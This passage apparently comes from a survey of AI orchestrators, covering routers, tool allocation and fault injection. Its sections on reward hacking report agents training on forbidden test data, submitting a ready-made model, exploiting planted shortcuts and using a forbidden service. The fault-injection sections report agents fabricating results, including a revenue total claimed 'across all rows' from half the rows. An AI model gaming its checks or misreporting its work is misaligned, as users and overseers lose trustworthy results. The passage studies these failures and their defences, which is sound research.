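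The argument from time is weaker for agents that stopped early. GPT-5.3 Codex finished in an average of 53 minutes on medium reasoning and 99 minutes on high. It could have tried reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and kept the earlier model if the new one was worse. Agents of the same kind that ran longer also tended to score higher, though this could be because their models were better in other ways. For tasks with answers that a program can check, not trying reinforcement learning was probably a missed opportunity.

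Berman and colleagues compared reinforcement learning more directly with a simpler method. They asked language models to balance a pendulum, make a one-legged robot hop, and keep a ball in the air with pinball flippers, either by writing a controller in Python or by training a policy. Nearly all the models did worse with the trained policy. To train one, a model had to define the reward and the training environment and make several other choices that depended on one another. GPT-5.4 was an exception on the pinball task, as the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. So whether reinforcement learning is the right tool depends on both the task and the orchestrator's skill in setting it up.

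### Higher scores without better models

Any training run needs a measure of success, and *reward hacking* is when a learner raises that measure without doing what its designer wanted. When the learner is a policy, the mismatch is between the orchestrator's goal and the tool's reward, as with the pouring robot rewarded only for speed. In PostTrainBench, the mismatch was between the user's goal of a better small model and the orchestrator's goal of a higher benchmark score.

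Some agents raised their scores by training their models on the test questions or close copies of them, which the rules forbade. Another had trouble training its model and submitted a ready-made one instead. Rank and colleagues used a language model to inspect the code from each run, and gave any run that broke the rules the score of the untrained model. One check of newer agents found 23 violations by five agents, including 12 by Opus 4.6 in 84 runs.

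Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, since the agent with the highest score also broke the rules most often. Their other results fit this suggestion poorly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no violations and two of the weaker agents had several.

Some cases may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on a set of function-calling examples that was labelled "train" but contained the test questions. If the agent relied on the label, the misuse was accidental, but the score was equally misleading. In another run, the same agent noted early on that it was not allowed to use a certain service to write training examples. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's input by then. If so, repeating important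 rules during a long run might help.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

Such cases are hard to count on ordinary benchmarks because nobody knows how many the inspection misses. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made them easier to count by using tasks with a known shortcut. Agents had to train a statistical model and raise its score on a public test. The researchers then measured the model on a hidden test where the shortcut did not work.

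In one task, several records came from the same source, such as one person or device. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could do well on that test by looking up the average for each source. The hidden test contained only new sources. A model that found the general pattern would do about equally well on both tests, while one that relied on looking up averages would do much worse on the hidden test.

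Two language models judged the runs and classed an average of 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. The rate was 82.5% in the task with shared sources and 16.3% in a task with random answers, where the honest result was that there was nothing to learn.

In half of the runs, the agents were told only to improve the public score, so some could reasonably have treated the shortcut as part of the job. The other half are better evidence because they included an explicit warning against this kind of shortcut. The warning reduced the rate of shortcut use from 60.2% to 54.0%. It helped most with GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, and made no clear difference for most of the other models.

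Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, so lack of understanding does not explain most of the cases. An orchestrator's notes can therefore contain signs of reward hacking that are missing from its final score. The judges saw the hidden test results before deciding, so the large gap between public and hidden scores in these runs does not independently confirm their judgements. A third judge from a different family of models gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

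Restricting what an agent can access may reduce reward hacking more than warning it does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with files and software tools, and found reward hacking in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Simple restrictions, such as removing access to files the task did not require, reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points (88% in relative terms), and the models completed as many tasks as before. This reduction is not directly comparable with the one Prasad and colleagues found, because the two studies used different tasks and definitions of reward hacking.

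The most important restriction on a training run is to keep some test data where the orchestrator cannot read it, so that the user can measure the finished model on that data once. If the user reports the result to the orchestrator and asks for another attempt, the orchestrator can gradually tune the model to the hidden test, so the user needs fresh data for the next check.

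## Tests of how work is allotted by ability and cost

To apply the cost rule, an orchestrator must estimate how likely each tool is to succeed at the task. Researchers have mostly tested such estimates on choices among language models of different prices, because these choices are easy to score using questions with known answers.

A router chooses a model once per request, a cascade can switch to a stronger model after a failed check, and an orchestrator can choose again at every step based on what has happened so far. For example, to fix a program, an orchestrator can have a cheap model search the files, a strong one find the cause of the fault, and the cheap one write a test for the repair. *Router-R1* (2025) describes an orchestrator that made significantly more calls to other models when questions required combining several facts.

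### How ToolOrchestra trains an orchestrator

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose which tool to use at each step. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The tools include web search, local file search, a Python interpreter, models that specialise in programming or mathematics, and general models up to GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. The trained model can take up to 50 turns on a task.

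The orchestrator's tool list describes models in the same way as other tools. To describe a model, the researchers gave it ten random training tasks and had another language model summarise how it did. According to its summary, Qwen3-32B is strong in mathematics and biology but weak at exact chemical names, and it sometimes gets the inputs of function calls wrong. Ten tasks give only a rough idea of ability, since a model that solves seven could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

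During training, the orchestrator attempts each task several times. The software records whether each attempt succeeded, how much money it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. It rescales each measure across the attempts, so that the cheapest attempt scores 1 for cost and the most expensive scores 0. A successful attempt's reward is a weighted sum of the rescaled measures, with weights between 0 and 1 that represent the user's preferences, and a failed attempt gets no reward.

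Suppose the user gives correctness and cost a weight of 1 each and ignores everything else. Three attempts at a task might turn out like this:

| Attempt | Correct? | Cost | Score for correctness | Score for cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 cents | 1 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| B | Yes | 20 cents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | No | 2 cents | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training makes attempts like A more likely. The cheapest attempt gets no reward because it failed, so the orchestrator cannot gain reward by giving up early. If all the attempts succeed, their rewards differ only because of cost, delay and tool preferences.

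Tool preferences work less well, because no weight can be negative and the reward therefore cannot directly express a wish to avoid a tool. In one example, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. The weights are 1 for local search and for two models that the company can host itself, and 0 for everything else. An attempt therefore earns more reward by calling the local tools more often, but loses none if it also sends the files to an outside model.

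Su and colleagues also changed the available tools and their prices from task to task, to stop the orchestrator from learning a fixed habit such as always calling GPT-5.

### Biases in untrained orchestrators

Before the training, Su and colleagues tested whether instructions alone would be enough. They gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B 300 very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Each could call GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini and two open models. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73% of cases. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, mostly GPT-5-mini. Su and colleagues see two biases, one towards related models and one towards the strongest tool regardless of cost.

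These percentages are weak evidence of bias, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may have been the best tools on the list. The scores in the main tests are better evidence. FRAMES contains questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer, and τ²-Bench contains simulated customer-service conversations. The costs and times are averages over the first two benchmarks.

| Model in charge | What it could call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
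|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5¢ | 25.6 |
| Trained orchestrator | Basic tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |

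GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate to other models than when it had only search, Python and similar tools. It also cost less to run, so it may have followed the instruction to save money too strictly and passed hard work to GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake of relying on GPT-5, and got a respectable score at three times the trained orchestrator's cost.

The trained orchestrator got most of its ability from the models it could call, and its training mattered most for cost. The two rows for Qwen3-8B show that access to stronger models raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.9 percentage points. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds.

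Su and colleagues also replaced the models the orchestrator could call with ones it had never used. It still beat every other orchestrator with the same tools, but it scored only 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and cost 34.8 cents per task. The new models did not include GPT-5, and without it the trained orchestrator did worse than GPT-5 had done alone with basic tools.

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 by only two points on Humanity's Last Exam, where Su and colleagues reported that it was 2.5 times as efficient. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, higher than the orchestrator's score, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The saving is therefore more convincing than the gain in accuracy. GPT-5 has since had several successors, and the same training might save more or less with current models and prices.

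### Rewarding individual decisions

ToolOrchestra gives one reward for a whole attempt, so if a 30-step attempt succeeds, an expensive call that contributed nothing gets as much credit as the call that solved the problem. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual decisions instead.

The orchestrator sets one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. It splits the milestone into subtasks, assigns each to a model, and records which subtasks need the results of others. The rest can run at the same time. Once it has the results, it sets the next milestone.

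During training, the software judges a decision by keeping everything that happened before it, having the orchestrator decide again, and running the task to the end. The alternatives share the same past, so a difference in their later costs is more likely to come from the decision itself. The cost reward compares each alternative with the average of the others from the same point. The success reward accounts for the number of attempts behind it. A decision that led to one success in one attempt earns 0.83, two successes in four attempts earn 0.92, and four in four earn 0.996. A decision with no successes earns 0.5, however many attempts were made.

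Liu and colleagues compared their orchestrator with 11 other systems on seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions. It scored highest on all seven, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. ToolOrchestra was not among the 11, so the test does not show which of the two methods is better.

Removing the cost reward made the models use 24% to 82% more text, depending on the type of task, but lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown little difference. The trained orchestrator also learned to allot work differently by task. During training, the share of calls to the cheaper of two models rose from 59% to 75% on competition mathematics and fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks.

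### How far routers fall short

Routing is harder because a router must predict which model will succeed before any model has tried. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 sets of questions, using 33 models. When the models differed in price, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or could match its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several others failed to match GPT-5 at any price. The commercial service OpenRouter, which used its own list of models, was 24.7% less accurate.

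Routers did worst on questions that few models could answer. In a test with 20 small models, 12% of the questions were answered correctly by three models or fewer. Two leading routers picked a model that answered correctly for only 24.6% and 23.2% of these questions. A random pick would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about which model to choose.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 methods for routing questions to models on five benchmarks and found that the accuracy of the top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, came first or second on four benchmarks and close behind the leaders on the fifth. Yet the best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an "oracle", an imaginary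 router that always picks a model that answers correctly.

The oracle has an unfair advantage if models sometimes get an answer right by luck. Lu and colleagues tested for this on one benchmark by having each model answer every question ten times and counting the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained, so little of it was due to luck.

A better explanation is that routers learn which models are good in general, but not which one will succeed on a particular question. The routers chose models in nearly the same proportions on hard questions as on all questions, although the correct answers to hard questions came from a wider range of models. Different routers often chose different models, but the questions one router gained over another were mostly offset by those it lost. When Lu and colleagues used about 13 times as much training data, a larger model to read the questions, and fuller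 training, accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points.

These tests suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt before choosing which model to use. This favours cascades and orchestrators, which already have access to such attempts. However, each attempt costs money, and a partial answer can look convincing but be wrong.

### Why routers overpay

Some routers use the most expensive model for almost everything once the budget allows it. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) examines this behaviour, which an earlier version of the paper called "routing collapse". On a benchmark with 11 models, several routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4 when given a generous budget. An oracle that picked the cheapest model that answered correctly used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

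Suppose a cheap model and one that costs ten times as much would each answer a request correctly 90% of the time, but the router predicts 89% for the cheap model and 90% for the expensive one. If the budget covers either model, the router picks the expensive one, so an error of one percentage point raises the price tenfold.

Suppose a router chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one that would do equally well. If its errors are equally likely to favour either model, it picks the expensive one half the time. If it also rates the expensive model two points too high on every request, and the gap between its predictions otherwise varies with a standard deviation of two points, it picks the expensive model 84% of the time. If the cheap model costs 1 and the expensive model costs 10, the average cost is 5.5 without the constant bias and 8.6 with it, compared with 1 for a perfect choice.

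Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with artificial scores. Random errors alone resulted in the expensive model being chosen in about half of close choices. When they added a small constant bonus for models that were stronger overall, the share rose to 68–79%, depending on the benchmark. In three types of trained router, the preference for expensive models came almost entirely from each model's average score, while the part of the score that depended on the question did not favour expensive models.

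The bias matters so much because close choices are common. On three of four benchmarks, more than 93% of requests had equally good models at different prices. Savings below a budget limit also don't count, whereas the cost rule subtracts the price of every call.

One remedy is to choose the expensive model only when its predicted lead is large. In the example, requiring a lead of more than four points would cut its share of requests from 84% to 16%, but the router would miss some requests where the expensive model was better. Lai and colleagues' router, EquiRouter, learns to rank models by quality and to choose the cheaper one when they are about equal. They report better cost efficiency on four benchmarks. In Lu and colleagues' test, an earlier version ranked near the top when both accuracy and cost counted, but was barely distinguishable from the other leaders.

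A router can also collapse onto the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of training-style requests, and the trained routers picked it almost every time. Removing information about the requests did not change their accuracy. On medical exam questions, such a router scored 39.2%, while perfect routing would have scored about 83%. Which model a router collapses onto therefore depends on which choices the training data reward.

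*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noise in the results for single questions, and proposes training routers on average results for groups of similar questions. Lai and colleagues' experiment suggests that noise alone is not enough to cause collapse. They also found that averaging over more neighbouring questions made one type of router choose expensive models more often, so the proposed training could strengthen this bias in some routers.

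### Commercial routers

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six routers that customers can buy or download, in 14 settings, on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. The baseline was a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Gemini was 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. Sending half the questions to each at random would therefore cost 52% as much as using Opus for everything and score about 0.8 points lower.

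At the same cost, no commercial router beat the random choice. Thirteen of the 14 settings did significantly worse, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. The other, vLLM Semantic Router, did about as well as the random choice, but the researchers had fitted it to their own training questions. Some routers did not have access to Gemini 3.7 Flash, but they also failed to beat a random choice between two models they did have.

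Part of the problem was the models the routers could choose from. Nadir, for example, offered only Claude models, and its cheaper options, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, were not among the best value for money. A router with many models was never more than 1 point better than one with two well-chosen models, even with perfect information about how hard each question was.

The routers' choices also depended little on difficulty, and the usual way of scoring routers may encourage this. Suppose a strong model correctly answers 99% of easy questions, 73% of moderately hard ones and 5% of very hard ones, while a cheap model answers 95%, 27% and 1%. Using the strong model raises accuracy by 46 percentage points on the moderately hard questions but by only 4 on the others. A router that maximises accuracy for its cost should therefore send the hardest questions to the cheap model.

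Wang and colleagues regard sending hopeless questions to the cheap model as a defect because they think users would want the stronger model to try, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement. The cost rule supports the practice if a wrong answer is worthless whichever model gives it, but the stronger model can be worth its price if a better failed attempt is still useful, as a partial proof may be.

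The usual scoring also rewards routers for sending questions with short answers to the strong model, because it is cheap to use on them. In one test, using the strong model for the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave an accuracy of 59.5%, only 1.6 points lower than using it for the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. Harder questions tend to have longer answers, so a router can score well while giving the hard work to the weaker model. Five of the commercial settings showed this pattern.

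These findings are less favourable to routers than Li and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different tests. Li and colleagues trained most of their routers on questions from the same sets as the test questions, and compared them with one model. Wang and colleagues mostly tested finished products on unfamiliar questions, against a stricter baseline, a mixture of two models. The model that did best in their test was the only one fitted to similar questions. A router is therefore more likely to help when its owner has results from the same kind of work.

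### A router or one strong model

For a company that handles many similar requests, the main reason to use a router is that models differ in price. Different models succeed on different questions, and Li and colleagues' best router used this to cut costs by nearly a third with no loss of accuracy. The trained orchestrator in ToolOrchestra cut costs by more than two thirds compared with GPT-5, though it also had the advantage of being able to respond to intermediate results.

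Using a single strong model avoids the risk of a router failing. GPT-5 did better with only basic tools than when it could also delegate, and most commercial routers did no better than choosing at random between two models. Someone still has to test many models to find a good pair, and test again when new models appear, but a router's designers have to do this too.

The evidence favours starting with one model, or a cheap and a strong one, and adding a router only if it beats a random mixture on the owner's tasks at the same cost. This conclusion applies to choices among general language models, which now have quite similar strengths. Wang and colleagues found that accounting for models' specialities only slightly improved predictions of which questions they would answer. A Bayesian optimiser, a solver and a robot's grasping policy differ much more from one another, and none of these studies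 tested whether an orchestrator can choose correctly among them.

### Spending an experimental budget

An orchestrator that runs experiments faces a similar choice between cheap and expensive evaluations. Suppose it has $1,000 to find the best of 20 training recipes for a model. A full test of one recipe costs $100 and a short test costs $10. It can fully test ten recipes chosen at random, which gives it a 50% chance of including the best one, or it can give all 20 a short test for $200 and spend the remaining $800 on full tests of the eight most promising.

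If the best recipe ranks among the top eight in the short tests 90% of the time, the second plan is much better. If the short tests don't predict the full result at all, the best recipe has only an 8 in 20, or 40%, chance of making the top eight, and the orchestrator has wasted $200. It therefore needs to find out early whether the short tests predict the full result, for example by running both tests on a few recipes.

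### From single questions to long tasks

Tests on single questions can greatly understate the value of a better model. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. The strong model gets each step right 99% of the time and costs 10 per step. The cheap model costs 1 per step and is just as accurate on 15 steps, but gets each of the other five right only 83% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, only four points below the strong model's.

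| Who does the work | Chance of completing the task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model throughout | 34% | 20 |
| Strong model throughout | 82% | 200 |
| Strong model on the five hard steps only | 82% | 65 |

Choosing a model at every step can therefore save far more than the single-question tests suggest, if the orchestrator correctly identifies the five hard steps. If it sends the wrong five steps to the strong model, the task costs 65 and still has only a 34% chance of success.

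Single-question tests also leave out the extra computation that switching models can require. A model stores intermediate calculations for the text it has processed, and another model normally cannot reuse them. If an orchestrator changes models late in a long conversation, the new model may have to process everything from the beginning. Wang and colleagues mention this as a reason that choosing a model separately at each turn can hurt performance, and they limited their study to single turns.

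In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step choices on longer tasks. Their orchestrator creates a new agent for each subtask and selects its instructions, background information, tools and model. Another language model can then read the traces, with their results and costs, and edit the orchestrator's instructions. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant, these edits raised the success rate slightly, by 3.03 percentage points, and cut the average cost by 18.5%, without retraining the orchestrator.

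In Ruan and colleagues' comparison without these edits, the system completed 80.0% of GAIA tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, while the best of the simpler systems completed 66.1% with the same model. The orchestrator also chose what information each agent received, so this lead cannot be attributed to the allotment of work alone. On a set of software repairs with DeepSeek V3.2, however, the system completed 76% of tasks, compared with 84% for a much simpler agent.

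## Experiments that make tools fail

An orchestrator can pick the right tool and still get a wrong result from it. To measure how often orchestrators notice, researchers deliberately introduce faults, a method called *fault injection* that engineers have long used on other computer systems. A program between the agent and its tools alters the reply to one chosen call and passes on the rest unchanged. The agent might get an error message instead of a file, or only half of the file. The researchers know the correct reply, so they can grade what the agent does with the altered one. The method only tests reactions to a broken tool, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent gives a working solver the wrong problem.

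### Honest and fabricated answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 tasks on a small but real computer system with files, databases, a web server and a command line. Each task had a second route to the answer in case the first tool failed. They introduced faults of nine kinds, targeting one tool call in each run. Some faults lasted for the whole run, while others were temporary and gave a repeated call a 50% chance of working.

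The experiment covered four models, with 525 faulted runs each (2,100 in all). Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as *fabricated* if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. It counted as an *honest failure* if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
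|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but more than three times as many fabricated answers.

Kaynar and colleagues call an answer "fabricated" whether the agent invented a number or calculated correctly from incomplete data. They also give no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, so some of the wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes.

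The results also varied by fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reported, but data incomplete or altered | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| No permission to read the file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
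| Program stopped with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or address not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

When agents lacked permission to read a file, they usually admitted that they could not finish the task. They rarely recovered, partly because the researchers had blocked them from changing the permissions. When the researchers removed the block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model reached only 4.2%.

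### A total from half the rows

In one example, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool reported success but returned only half the rows. The agent added these up and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750, so the answer was 34% too low.

The agent's arithmetic was right and all its numbers came from the tool. Repeating the call would have returned incomplete data again, because the fault was persistent. To discover the problem, the agent needed a figure from another source, such as a row count from the command line.

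The 38.3% rate probably understates the danger of incomplete data. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault left the data unchanged, for example because the reply had only one row. If every fabricated answer came from the runs with altered data, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues broke the same tool call in three ways to test whether the content of the tool's reply affects how often agents fabricate answers. Agents did so in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a refusal. This is better evidence than the comparison of nine faults, because those faults did not all occur in the same tasks. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% after a partial result and 0% after a refusal) but slight for the smaller Llama model (37% and 33%).

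The researchers also conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their analysis, however, the kind of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%.

### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed anything wrong along the way, which their final answers do not show. It ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, using simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. It tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

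Three of the faults were obvious: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. The fourth was a silent error, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Some trials had no fault. Another language model read the tool's reply and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. It did this without knowing whether there was a fault.

Agents treated the tool's reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error, 58.8% after a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% when the tool had worked correctly. The rates for the three types of explicit error were within one percentage point of one another, although each type required a different response.

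The 26.8% rate of complaints about correct replies matters because an agent that complained about a quarter of all replies at random would seem to detect a quarter of silent faults. If agents truly noticed some silent faults and complained about the rest as often as they complained about correct replies, a true detection rate of 44% would produce the observed 59%, because 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.268 is about 0.59. On this estimate, agents missed more than half of the silent faults. The same calculation gives 88% for loud faults.

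A check can also do harm by rejecting good results. In the earlier example of a cheap tool backed up by a strong one, a check that finds 58.8% of failures but rejects 26.8% of good results does slightly more harm than good.

The baseline is approximate. The judging model agreed with a human in 86% of the cases both assessed, and it assessed fault-free trials at their midpoint, while most faults came before the midpoint.

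Kraishan also compared the final state of each simulated service with its state after a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a silent fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. The difference was not significant. Silent faults may still do harm, because this comparison would miss an error like the one in the revenue total. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user, for example, leaves the account unchanged.

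*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of silent faults. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% when one tool returned a temporary error message, and only 6% when a tool returned a temporary silent fault, even though repeating the call would have fixed it. The prompt told agents to take every fact from a tool and never replace a result with their own knowledge, which may have discouraged them from doubting the tools' results.

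*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five agent configurations. They averaged between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for faults in running a tool, and between 4.2 and 5.2 for faults in the data it returned.

### Whether the agent could have known

An agent cannot detect a faulty reply from a tool if nothing it has seen contradicts that reply. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) altered a simulated airline's system so that it reported a booking change as successful without saving it. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Of those 101 runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged booking in 17, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never looked in 57.

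The agents could have looked up the booking at any time, so most of these failures came from not checking. Models differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna had the contrary evidence before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of 30. In a separate comparison, removing a small cue to look again raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

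In another test, He et al. altered a tool's reply so that the return flight was dated before the outbound flight. The reply itself showed that the return date was impossible, but agents relied on it in all 149 runs.

Agents can also accept a wrong result when they could have worked out the right one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered replies from a web search, a program that runs code and a language model that summarises documents. Without a tool, 14 models solved 85% of the arithmetic problems on average. The researchers then changed the code's numerical results by 1% to 100%, sometimes also reversing the sign. Even on problems they had solved without the tool, the models used the altered number 33.5% of the time on average. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, and even wrote down the correct one, but still gave the user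 the wrong answer without a warning.

Newer models had the same weakness. In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false information about half the time.

### Whether reasoning helps

Kaynar and colleagues reran their tasks without letting agents write out their reasoning before each action. The share of runs with fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase for every model. Kraishan seems to have found the opposite, because reasoning models treated a faulty reply as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models they were paired with.

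The two experiments changed different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning, while some of Kraishan's pairs were separately trained models. The ordinary models in those pairs could also write comments between tool calls.

They also measured different things. In Kraishan's test, an agent whose private reasoning showed that it had noticed a fault, but which changed its plan without mentioning it, would count as not noticing. This may have happened often, since the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than the ordinary models.

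Yang and colleagues measured whether the wrong value reached the final answer. In two pairs of Qwen3 models, the thinking version adopted false search results less often (58% against 76% for the larger pair, and 63% against 82% for the smaller) and also adopted fewer altered calculations. Yet Qwen had the largest drop in noticing of any family in Kraishan's test, at 16.6 points. The most likely explanation is that reasoning models act on some faults without mentioning them, though no study has tested this directly.

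Neither study found that written reasoning helped agents recover. In one, agents answered correctly 45.5% of the time without written reasoning and 45.6% with it. In the other, Kraishan found no significant difference in recovery. Written reasoning mainly led agents to admit failure instead of giving a wrong answer.

### Whether a warning helps

The idea of warning a model about its tools goes back at least to Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 300 arithmetic problems and gave them the output of a broken calculator, which had a wrong digit, a wrong sign or the wrong number of digits. Warning the models that the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output improved most results.

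The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could detect faults in the output of two parts of a simulated household robot, an object detector and a movement planner. The models had to accept or reject each output. The F1 score in the table combines recall (the share of relevant cases found) with precision (the share of identified cases that were correct), and a perfect score is 100.

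| Study | Models and measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5, correct answers with the broken calculator | 46% | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4, same test | 86% | 89% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, F1 on the robot's planned movements | 64 | 64 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tasks completed after a temporary silent fault | 7% | 43% |
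| Zhu and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7, same test | 10% | 9% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Four models, fabrication after denied permission | 15% | 6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Four models, fabrication after incomplete data | 38% | 40% |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, silent faults noticed | 61% | 60% |

Warnings seem to help most when the model can check the result. A model can redo a sum, which explains the gain with the broken calculator. ToolMaze's silent faults included physically impossible values and missing fields, which a careful reader can spot. Kraishan's silent fault could be a plausible number that nothing else in the conversation contradicted. An instruction to check such a number helps only if the agent looks for another source.

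The wording of the prompt matters too. Kraishan asked agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. The ToolMaze prompt included instructions to check whether fields were present and values made sense, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a step. In Sun and colleagues' robot test, when Gemini answered without written reasoning, the general warning raised its score for planned movements from 49 to 55, and a list of typical faults raised it to 63.

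Kraishan suggests that the difference may also arise because an agent in the middle of a long task has more to attend to than a model judging one output. This is plausible, but the test covered one sentence and two versions of one model. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify results reduced the use of false information from all three of their tools.

### Checking answers in code

A program can compare an answer with the tools' outputs without relying on the agent to notice a problem. Kaynar and colleagues built such a check into a system they call the Monitor. It works as follows:

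1. The program picks out the main values in the agent's answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If the answer has no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the program recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
3. If the values appear nowhere in the outputs, or the recalculation gives a different result, the program asks the agent to revise its answer.
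4. If the answer passes, a language model checks whether it addresses the question the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken objection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer. With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This improvement cannot be attributed to the code checks alone, because the Monitor also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to advise them after an error.

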